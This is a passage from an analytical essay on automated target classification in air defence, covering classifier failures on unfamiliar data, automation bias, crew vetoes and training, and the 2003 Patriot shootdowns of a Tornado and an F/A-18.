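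Accuracy also depends on the angle from which a sensor sees an object. In another of Shaya's experiments, networks were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time when the radar looked down at the same single angle as in training. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. An attacker that approaches from an unusual height or turns sharply could cause the same problem for an air defence radar.

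A classifier can fail almost completely on types of object that were not in its training data. *AirGuard* (2026) describes one that separates drones from birds using simulated radar echoes. After training on two four-rotor drones, a crow and an eagle, it recognised both drones more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But it classified an eight-rotor aircraft as a bird 95.5 per cent of the time, although the aircraft was much larger than any of the birds. A defence that used this classifier to discard birds would have ignored nearly every such aircraft.

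A detector can also lose accuracy when the sensor changes. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, and scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well it found drones without raising false alarms. On the second camera's video, a detector trained on the first camera's video scored 0.46, while one trained on the second's scored 0.69. When they swapped the cameras, the loss was negligible. In one recording, the camera appeared to adjust its contrast automatically, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. These cameras were working normally. Damage, dirt or a failing component could alter the image in ways that the training recordings don't include.

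However, a change in the data does not necessarily make the verdict unreliable. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports that recordings from a new microphone formed a clearly separate group inside the network, but the researchers expected this to have little effect on the network's performance in their setting.

Deception differs from these other causes because the enemy chooses the unfamiliar case. An enemy may use decoys, jam the sensor or make a weapon look like something harmless. If a classifier is right about 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects in a random test, an enemy who discovers an object it gets wrong can send that object every time. Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to performance against an enemy who adapts.

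The table compares the main results. The figures for Liu and colleagues are the best that any of ten methods achieved in each condition.

| Test | Change from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya, 40 vehicles | New landscapes | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Liu and colleagues, 40 vehicles | New sides of the vehicle | 96.4% correct | 29.0% correct |
| Liu and colleagues, 40 vehicles | Different radar frequency band | 96.4% correct | 89.2% correct |
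| Rainey and colleagues, 10 vehicles | Simulated to real images | 94% correct | 79% correct |
| *AirGuard*, drones and birds | Eight-rotor aircraft | Over 99.9% of trained drones recognised | 4.5% recognised |
| Lenhard and colleagues, thermal video | Different dataset | 46% of drones found | 0.1% found |

The small loss from a new frequency band shows that networks can handle some changes, but engineers can't assume they know which ones without testing.

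The defence also needs to know when to distrust a verdict. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the rate of success, so that nine in ten labels scored at 90 per cent are right. Engineers can adjust the scores until they match on test images, but the adjustment may hold only for similar images. If Shaya's network had kept an average confidence of 97 per cent in the new landscapes, its scores would have overstated its accuracy by 74 percentage points. Shaya describes some of the wrong labels as confident, but published accuracy figures rather than confidence scores. Rainey and colleagues did not measure calibration either.

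Lenhard and colleagues provide a rough substitute. When they counted every detection with a confidence of at least 0.25, 3 per cent of one detector's alarms were false on its own dataset, 10 per cent on video from an unfamiliar camera and 98 per cent on a third dataset. The third dataset was an extreme case, with false colours and drones filmed from the air, and the detector found hardly any of the drones. Still, the same minimum score gave very different levels of reliability. The captain in the earlier example, who should fire when an object is more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile, can't apply that threshold to the detector's score if the probability that a given score represents changes with the camera.

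### Flagging unfamiliar objects and declining to classify them

A separate check can measure how closely an object resembles the training data. Rainey and colleagues used one that works inside the network, where each image becomes a list of 256 numbers. The check calculates the distance between a new image's list and the nearest training image's list, and flags the new image if that distance is greater than a limit that 99 per cent of the training images meet.

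The check flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, none of which had anything to do with the task. It did less well on real radar images of the vehicles. With the most accurate of the four networks that the researchers examined closely, it flagged 432 of 1,345 images, but the network had classified 336 of those correctly. It also passed 76 images that the network had mislabelled. Discarding the flagged images would have raised accuracy from 87 to 92 per cent, but also removed almost a third of the verdicts. Rainey and colleagues concluded that unfamiliarity was not a good proxy for error.

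Designers can also let the classifier answer "unknown". *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tests this on simulated radar profiles of aircraft under jamming, with nine known types and three unknown ones. The system accepted 99.75 per cent of the known aircraft as known and was 96.3 per cent accurate on them. If one known and one unknown aircraft are picked at random, there is a 90.5 per cent chance that the system ranks the unknown one as less familiar. A crew would also need to know what share of unknown aircraft the system would reject at its chosen setting, which this figure does not give.

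An object the machine declines to classify may still be a threat. In the earlier raid of twenty slow drones, a check that flagged a third of them would send about seven to the operator, who would need 105 of the 248 seconds available to examine them at 15 seconds each. Against the supersonic missile, a single examination would use almost all the crew's time. For threats that fast, someone has to decide beforehand whether the system should fire or hold fire when it labels an object "unknown".

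Shaya suggests a rule that does not require a better network. The viewing angle is usually known, so the system can compare it with the angles in its library and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* supports using this information, since classifiers given the viewing angle outperformed those that were not. But the benefit of Shaya's rule has not been measured, and the rule offers no protection against an object that is missing from the library.

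### Adding sensors and retraining

Combining different kinds of evidence can correct many mistakes within the training data. *AirGuard* uses two features of the radar echo, the target's profile and the small frequency shifts that moving rotors or wings produce. Average accuracy was 95.3 per cent with the profile alone, 97.8 per cent with the frequency shifts alone and 99.4 per cent with both. The classifier wrongly classified 38 per cent of owls as drones when it used the profile alone, and 1.3 per cent when it used both features.

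The classifier that mistook the eight-rotor aircraft for a bird was already using both features. Both came from the same echo, and the training data contained no examples of the aircraft. A thermal camera would provide different evidence, but a classifier using its images might fail at the same moment if its training data also lacked the aircraft. A written rule could be more useful here than another learned classifier, because an engineer who knows that no bird is that large can write the rule without collecting examples.

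Adding the missing object to the training data can fix the failure but make the classifier worse at recognising other objects. *AirGuard* reports that when the classifier was trained on a broader set that included the eight-rotor aircraft, its recognition rate for that aircraft rose from 4.5 to 99.7 per cent. But its rate for another drone, a four-rotor model that was in neither training set, fell from 99.6 to 88.4 per cent. During a war, engineers would have to test each update on old threats as well as new ones, which would delay its delivery to the crews who needed it.

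Partial retraining can make the remaining gaps worse. Shaya gave a network images of 30 types of vehicle from a new viewing angle but left out ten other types at that angle. When the new angle was 45 degrees from the old one, the network correctly identified the ten missing types only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had been given no images from the new angle. It mistook 89.5 per cent of the images of the missing types for one of the 30 others. Shaya attributes this to the network having learned to treat the look of the new angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

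The network was right 69 per cent of the time about those 30, so a user could easily believe that it worked well at the new angle. The same thing could happen in a war. After a few weeks a force may have thousands of recordings of its own aircraft and the enemy's common drones in new conditions, but none of a missile that the enemy has held back. Retraining a network on those recordings could make it more likely to mistake the missile for something familiar.

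Retraining also requires correct labels. Wreckage may reveal what a destroyed drone was, but an object that flew past and disappeared may never get a reliable label. If engineers use the classifier's own verdicts instead, they will train the next version on the current one's mistakes.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a fault in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type, so that many fail at once. Suppose ten batteries observe the same friendly aircraft, and each has a 1 per cent chance of labelling it hostile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10²⁰. If they run identical software on identical data, they all give the same answer, so the chance that at least one is wrong and the chance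 that all ten are wrong are both 1 per cent.

Ten identical batteries produce the same number of wrong labels on average as ten different but equally accurate ones. The identical batteries make mistakes on fewer occasions, but all ten make each mistake together. They therefore cannot check one another, and agreement among all ten is worth no more than one verdict.

In practice, batteries see an aircraft from different angles and distances, so their errors will usually fall between these extremes. Using different networks could make their errors less alike. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same design and training data, varying only their random starting values. On real images from a much steeper angle, the networks' accuracy ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent. That test had just 114 images of two vehicles, but it suggests that networks may respond very differently to unfamiliar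 data. If they all lack examples of the same missile, though, many may still fail to recognise it.

Once engineers find a fault in shared software, one correction can repair every copy, but the danger is greatest before they find it. Scharre argues that the damage depends on how much a system can do before somebody intervenes, and that a person who approves each shot can stop a fault from repeating. In automatic mode, several batteries could fire before anyone noticed that they were making the same mistake.

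### Limited machines against limited crews

A crew's experience is limited too. Many operators have never faced a real attack, and simulators can have the same gaps as a classifier's training data. More hours spent watching airliners won't teach an operator to recognise a secret missile. So a machine that is often wrong about unfamiliar objects may still do better than the people who would replace it.

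Scharre accepts that machines may well outperform people in normal conditions, but thinks people adapt better to situations that the designers did not foresee. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement. An operator can reason that a bird five metres across is impossible, or remember a briefing about a new drone. But the operator may also be confident and wrong, as participants in the shooting experiments were after very brief looks.

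Whether a machine's verdicts are more accurate than a crew's depends partly on how many objects are unfamiliar. In an invented example, a machine correctly classifies 99 per cent of familiar objects and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a crew correctly classifies 90 and 70 per cent. The machine is more accurate overall as long as fewer than about 31 per cent of objects are unfamiliar. If a short deadline reduces the crew's accuracy to 75 and 60 per cent, that threshold rises to about 71 per cent. A test therefore favours the machine if it uses only familiar objects, and the crew if it sets no deadline.

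A fair comparison would give the machine and the crew the same objects, sensor data and deadline. The machine could use all of the time to collect more sensor readings. If the crew would normally hear radio calls or know the airline schedules, a second round should include that information, since access to it is one reason to have a crew. The organisers would have to include unfamiliar objects, keep them secret from both the developers and the operators, and report those results separately. Otherwise, good results on many easy cases could hide total failure on a new missile.

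Testers comparing a machine with a crew should count false engagements and missed threats separately, and record what happened to each object that either declined to classify. Both could have the same accuracy even if one erred mostly by shooting at friends and the other mostly by letting attackers through.

The test would need to be large. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A perfect score on 100 unfamiliar objects is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without an error. Thousands of frames from one drone flight would not be enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and likely to produce the same mistake.

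## How well crews correct a machine in the last seconds

Crews usually check the machine's decision for mistakes rather than work out their own from scratch. To improve on that decision, an operator must have information the machine lacks, realise that it matters and act on it before the interceptor launches.

### What a person can add

Some of this information comes from outside the sensors. An operator may have heard on the radio that a damaged aircraft is coming home with a dead transponder, while the software has only a track with no IFF response. It can also help to know friendly plans, such as that bombers are due back along that route within ten minutes. An operator may also doubt a track that seems implausible. If the screen shows a ballistic missile, but no other radar has detected a launch and the enemy has no launchers in that direction, the most likely explanation may be an equipment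 fault.

Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested the value of such knowledge for the U.S. Army. Volunteers without air defence training identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile from five cues, none of them conclusive. The computer used four of the cues, and the volunteers had to discover the fifth. When there were few aircraft to judge, every arrangement that involved a person did better than the computer alone. The experiment was small, and its design favoured people by giving them a useful cue the computer did not have. An operator who sees only what the machine has already processed may have much less to contribute.

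### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. An operator may approve a shot at a friendly aircraft because the system labelled it hostile, or overlook an attacker because the system raised no alarm. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, algorithm aversion.

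*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked for both mistakes in 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their minds.

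In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

The study recorded cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the study seems to have included trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the study counted 516. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge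 that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference but say that they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before many people had used modern AI tools. The cadets were also not trained air defence operators.

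People tend to rely more on a machine when they have less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on diagnosing tissue samples, 28 participants received AI advice with and without time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure. Participants with more professional experience relied on the advice less.

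In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system and then made a final decision. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

The system's help raised their average accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, with the largest gain when they had only 2 seconds to look. But they would have done better by always accepting its answer. To end up at 79 per cent, they must have overruled at least 14 per cent of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Unlike the volunteers in the air defence experiment, they had no cues beyond those the machine had.

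When the system was wrong, seeing its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44 per cent after a 2-second look and by 31 per cent after a 10-second look. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two system errors at each time limit. Hua and colleagues therefore leave open whether time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes.

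According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), earlier studies suggest that people under time pressure stick to whatever comes first, whether the machine's recommendation or their own initial judgement. An air defence operator usually sees a track with the machine's label already attached. Asking operators to judge the track before seeing the label would make their check more independent, but would take time. In one of those earlier studies, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first.

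Automated advice does not always improve decisions. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high pressure, mainly because people missed more dangerous items. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 per cent) than without one (88.3 per cent). But in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues found that an imperfect aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile made participants faster and more accurate.

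A more reliable machine makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 99 correct proposals has good reason to accept the next one, and little practice in recognising a wrong one.

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with simulated drones in which false alarms made operators less likely to respond quickly and correctly to later alerts. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. A crew that sees its classifier mistake an obvious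 airliner for a missile might therefore ignore it when it correctly identifies a missile that they cannot recognise themselves.

Showing the reasons for a recommendation can help people decide when to follow it. If the display shows that a "hostile" label depends mainly on a missing IFF reply, an operator who knows the aircraft's transponder is broken can see why the label may be wrong. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, such explanations usually help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and most studies found that they did not slow decisions. But in some studies they had no benefit or made people more likely to agree with the machine even when it was wrong.

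### Hours of watching, then seconds to act

The participants in these experiments knew they would have to make a decision every few seconds, whereas an air defence crew may watch harmless traffic for weeks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts how Major General Michael Vane, then head of the U.S. Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whom Vane asked to investigate Patriot's errors in Iraq, replies that people cannot be expected to stay fully alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens.

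Smith and colleagues studied fatigue in 36 active-duty U.S. military personnel whose job includes finding threats in sonar images of the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They did one session without help while they were fresh and three with an aid that highlighted possible targets. As they grew tired, they detected targets about as well with the aid as before, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also trusted the aid less, although its performance had not changed. Participants never worked without the aid while tired, so the experiment does not show how much the aid offset their fatigue. But it gives commanders reason to be wary of an operator's certainty near the end of a long watch.

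Before correcting the machine, an operator who has let it handle the routine work also needs time to find out which aircraft are nearby, what the system is doing and why. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured this delay in 204 students who managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the others, the software changed an aircraft's height without asking. In both groups, it missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

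The students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed, though they resolved about as many. A delay that long would use up three-quarters of the 16 seconds that the crew in the earlier example had to judge a supersonic missile. The comparison is rough, because the conflicts in the simulation developed slowly and the students had less need to hurry.

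Higher workload hurt performance in both groups. When a student's reported workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. An equal rise in fatigue made success 1.4 times less likely. Students who trusted the software more performed better, although an earlier study by the same research group had found that higher trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may help when it reflects a better sense of what the machine will do, so telling a crew to trust the machine less may not help.

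### Approving a shot and stopping one

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, compare semi-automatic mode, or "management by consent", with automatic mode, or "management by exception". Except when almost no time remains, they prefer consent because it forces the operator to stay involved. They work for a defence contractor and base this preference on general research into automation, not on a direct test of the two modes.

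Letting operators veto engagements instead of approving each one saves button presses, but it may not reduce the judgement required. Suppose a system proposes 24 engagements, 20 against real threats and 4 false. An operator who makes no mistakes would press a button 20 times to approve the real ones, or 4 times to veto the false ones. At one second per press, the veto saves 16 seconds. But the operator still has to examine all 24 tracks to find the 4 mistakes, which takes two minutes in either mode if each track takes 5 seconds. Requiring approval still protects a friendly aircraft if the operator is distracted or runs out of time, but not if the operator presses "approve" out of habit.

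The air defence experiment by Chinnis and colleagues suggests a way to use the operator's limited attention better. In one arrangement, the computer identified every aircraft and the operator could reverse any of its decisions. In another, it sent the operator only the aircraft whose cues conflicted most. When there were many aircraft, only the second arrangement kept the full benefit of having a person involved. In the example, if the system picked out 6 doubtful tracks that included all 4 mistakes, the operator could examine them in 30 seconds. The method fails when the computer misidentifies an aircraft whose cues show little conflict, because that track never reaches the operator.

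Even an operator who reaches the right judgement may not act on it. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (2023), Camacho, Bolton and colleagues gave 14 people, including four active-duty soldiers, 20 seconds to decide whether to fire at each simulated target. All four soldiers said they recognised when they should not shoot, but some fired anyway. The sample is far too small to show how often this happens, but the result suggests that asking operators what they noticed is not enough to test whether they can stop a shot.

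### Why a poorly trained crew may add nothing

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If operators do not know when the system tends to be wrong, they have no basis for disagreeing with it and will approve whatever it proposes. A regulation may require their consent for every shot, but the system will shoot down the same objects it would have without them. Hawley writes that developers and commanders have sometimes thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement for human control.

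More drill does not necessarily make crews better at correcting a machine. Hawley calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and argues that crews who learn only fixed drills become brittle in the same way. Operators drilled to fire whenever the screen shows a certain symbol will respond quickly and correctly in familiar cases, but they will repeat the software's mistake when the symbol is wrong.

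The evidence comes from Hawley's decades of work with Patriot, the investigation of its two attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and later tests of new Patriot software. Similar errors still occurred in those tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. This evidence supports the argument about drills, but it does not include a controlled comparison of crews with different training. Hawley had also warned of such errors in 1992, so the argument is not only hindsight.

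Hawley does not oppose all automatic fire. He accepts that an attack by many ballistic missiles at once clearly requires a high level of automation. Such an attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot, or who supervised the system too closely for it to respond in time. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, where Hawley considers automatic fire appropriate. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the system is more likely to misidentify an aircraft.

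### When a veto helps

A simple calculation shows why the same crew can be useful in one attack and harmful in another. Suppose that, during an attack, a system in automatic mode proposes F false engagements and H engagements of real threats. The crew vetoes a share q of the false ones, which prevents q × F false engagements. It also wrongly stops or delays a share r of the engagements of real threats, so r × H threats get through. If C_F and C_H are again the harms from a false engagement and a missed threat, the veto does more good than harm when:

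q·F·C_F > r·H·C_H

If the crew vetoes half of 4 false proposals (q = 0.5) and 5% of 20 real threats (r = 0.05), it prevents two false engagements and lets one threat through. The veto is worth having if a missed threat is less than twice as bad as a false engagement. The table shows how this limit changes with the attack and the crew. All the values are invented.

| Case | F | H | q | r | False engagements prevented | Threats let through | Veto helps if a missed threat is less than |
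|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 2 times as bad |
| Few real threats | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 40 times as bad |
| Mass attack | 4 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 times as bad |
| Crew that rarely objects | 4 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 times as bad |
| Crew that often objects | 4 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 times as bad |

For the crewed ship in the earlier example, missing a threat was nine times as bad as shooting down a friendly fighter. At that ratio, the veto helps only when there are few real threats. If the doubtful aircraft were airliners, and shooting one down counted as a harm of 20, the crew in the original example would prevent a harm of 40 and allow a harm of 9, so the veto would be well worth having.

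In the mass attack example, the number of threats rises tenfold while the number of false proposals stays the same. If debris and decoys also multiplied the false proposals, the balance could stay the same. But with so many more tracks to examine, the crew would probably catch a smaller share of the errors and delay more of the correct shots.

The formula also assumes that a threat always gets through when the crew wrongly stops or delays the shot. As with the threshold for firing, C_H is lower if the interceptor might have missed anyway, and r is smaller if the crew can reverse a wrong veto in time. The formula leaves out attackers that the machine never proposes to engage, which a veto cannot affect but an alert crew might notice.

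Raising q without raising r is difficult. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI advice, found that people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. The extra time may not have been the cause, since those who took longer may have faced harder cases. In air defence, thinking longer can also raise r directly, because a correct shot may come too late.

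Participants in the face matching experiment must have rejected at least 14 per cent of correct proposals. If r were that high for a crew, nearly 3 of the 20 threats would get through. A crew with better information than the machine might do much better, but the example shows why testers should measure r as well as q.

### What training changes

The clearest experimental evidence that training can improve such decisions comes from *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026). Forty military aircrew flew a low-level mission in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target and stated its position relative to a landmark, and the participants had up to 10 seconds to say whether the statement was correct. Eighteen of them then spent about 45 minutes on 160 practice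 cases, with an explanation after each answer, while the other 22 had no extra practice.

Practice made people faster and more accurate. A day later, the trained group's error rate had fallen from 48 to 25 per cent and its average response time from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. The untrained group's error rate fell from 51 to 43 per cent and its response time from 7.9 to 7.1 seconds.

But half of the statements were false, so guessing would have produced an error rate of 50 per cent. Before training, the aircrew did hardly better than that, so they had a lot of room to improve. They also practised the same kind of judgement that the test measured. The experiment does not show whether the training would help with an unfamiliar kind of error, or with one mistake among hundreds of correct proposals. Frequent errors in training could also teach a crew to reject too many good proposals.

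In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley recommends training that develops expertise, which he defines as the ability to think critically about situations that no drill covers. Operators would practise difficult cases under expert instructors and learn how the system reaches its conclusions. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school tried this with an operational Patriot unit and reported positive results, though the article gives no figures. The Army then let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

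The Army changed some of its training after 2003. According to Hawley, it began to accept that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like those in Iraq to its exercises and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made the training substantially longer. Armed Forces Journal quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had concluded from a test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

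Better courses may achieve little if operators do not stay in the job. Research that Hawley cites suggests that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent on a system this complex, but the Army's personnel rules regularly moved them on before then. Hawley also came to doubt whether any amount of training could make people reliable supervisors of a system that runs almost entirely by itself. If that is right, commanders cannot assume that a trained crew will catch the machine's mistakes. They need to measure how many mistakes the crew catches and how many correct shots it stops.

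## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic fire and two friendly aircraft

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 22 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The officer whose order triggered the launch at the F/A-18 apparently had not meant to fire yet.

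### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

Hawley learned from an engineer at Patriot's main contractor that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the American defence against nuclear missiles. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Firing on weak evidence made sense for Safeguard because a missed warhead could destroy a city, and there were hardly any friendly aircraft at the edge of space to hit by mistake.

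That reasoning does not hold in the crowded lower airspace that Patriot defends. Operators could also switch Patriot's automatic mode on or off but had few ways to influence its decisions while it ran. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use it. The Army kept the mode because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

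The 1991 Gulf War changed that policy. The Army had begun upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was convinced afterwards that the mode worked, although The Register's *Patriot missile* reports that later analysis cut the estimated share of Scuds destroyed from 40–50 per cent to 5–10 per cent. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. After the war, the Army gave crews less training and put less experienced people at the consoles.

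A series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the Army did not cover it in training or written procedures. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying their Tornado back to base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, the aircraft was following the published speed and height for its return and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its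 screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at the battery. The crew received no IFF response from the track and fired. The interceptor killed both men.

Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

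According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. When the software mislabelled the Tornado as one of these missiles, it made the aircraft look dangerous and let the crew shoot without asking anyone.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, and an encrypted Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any interrogation during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simple unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory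 factor, though a power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the sky that others had. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had that picture.

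Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the particular threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had used more of the minute available to it, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved this shot.

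U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder for the misidentification. It added that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, told The Register that the official account left serious questions open. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound. A HARM covers about 37 km in a minute and a Tornado at Postol's estimated speed covers about 15 km, so a radar should be able to tell them apart by speed alone. The broad criteria may explain the confusion, but the Ministry of Defence did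 not publish the speeds they allowed.

Postol also inferred that the battery had not been recording its data, so nobody could be certain it had interrogated the Tornado properly. That would weaken the case for a transponder fault. But the board also suspected a fault because it found no firm evidence that the Tornado had replied to any interrogator during the whole flight.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still choose a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

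On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

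The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The order had the same effect as an order to fire. Two interceptors destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

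Sources disagree about what Patriot had detected. Hawley's 2017 account describes a false track, later traced to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newer of the two types in use, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In this version, with no missile to find, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. Central Command and Hawley's own 2007 report describe a real aircraft that Patriot misclassified.

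Postol hypothesised, as MIT Technology Review reported, that batteries close together might have picked up each other's radar signals, generated false targets and matched them with real aircraft. This could connect the two versions. If it happened here, the second battery's report added little confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both batteries. The command centre's label was not an independent check either, since it followed the first battery's report.

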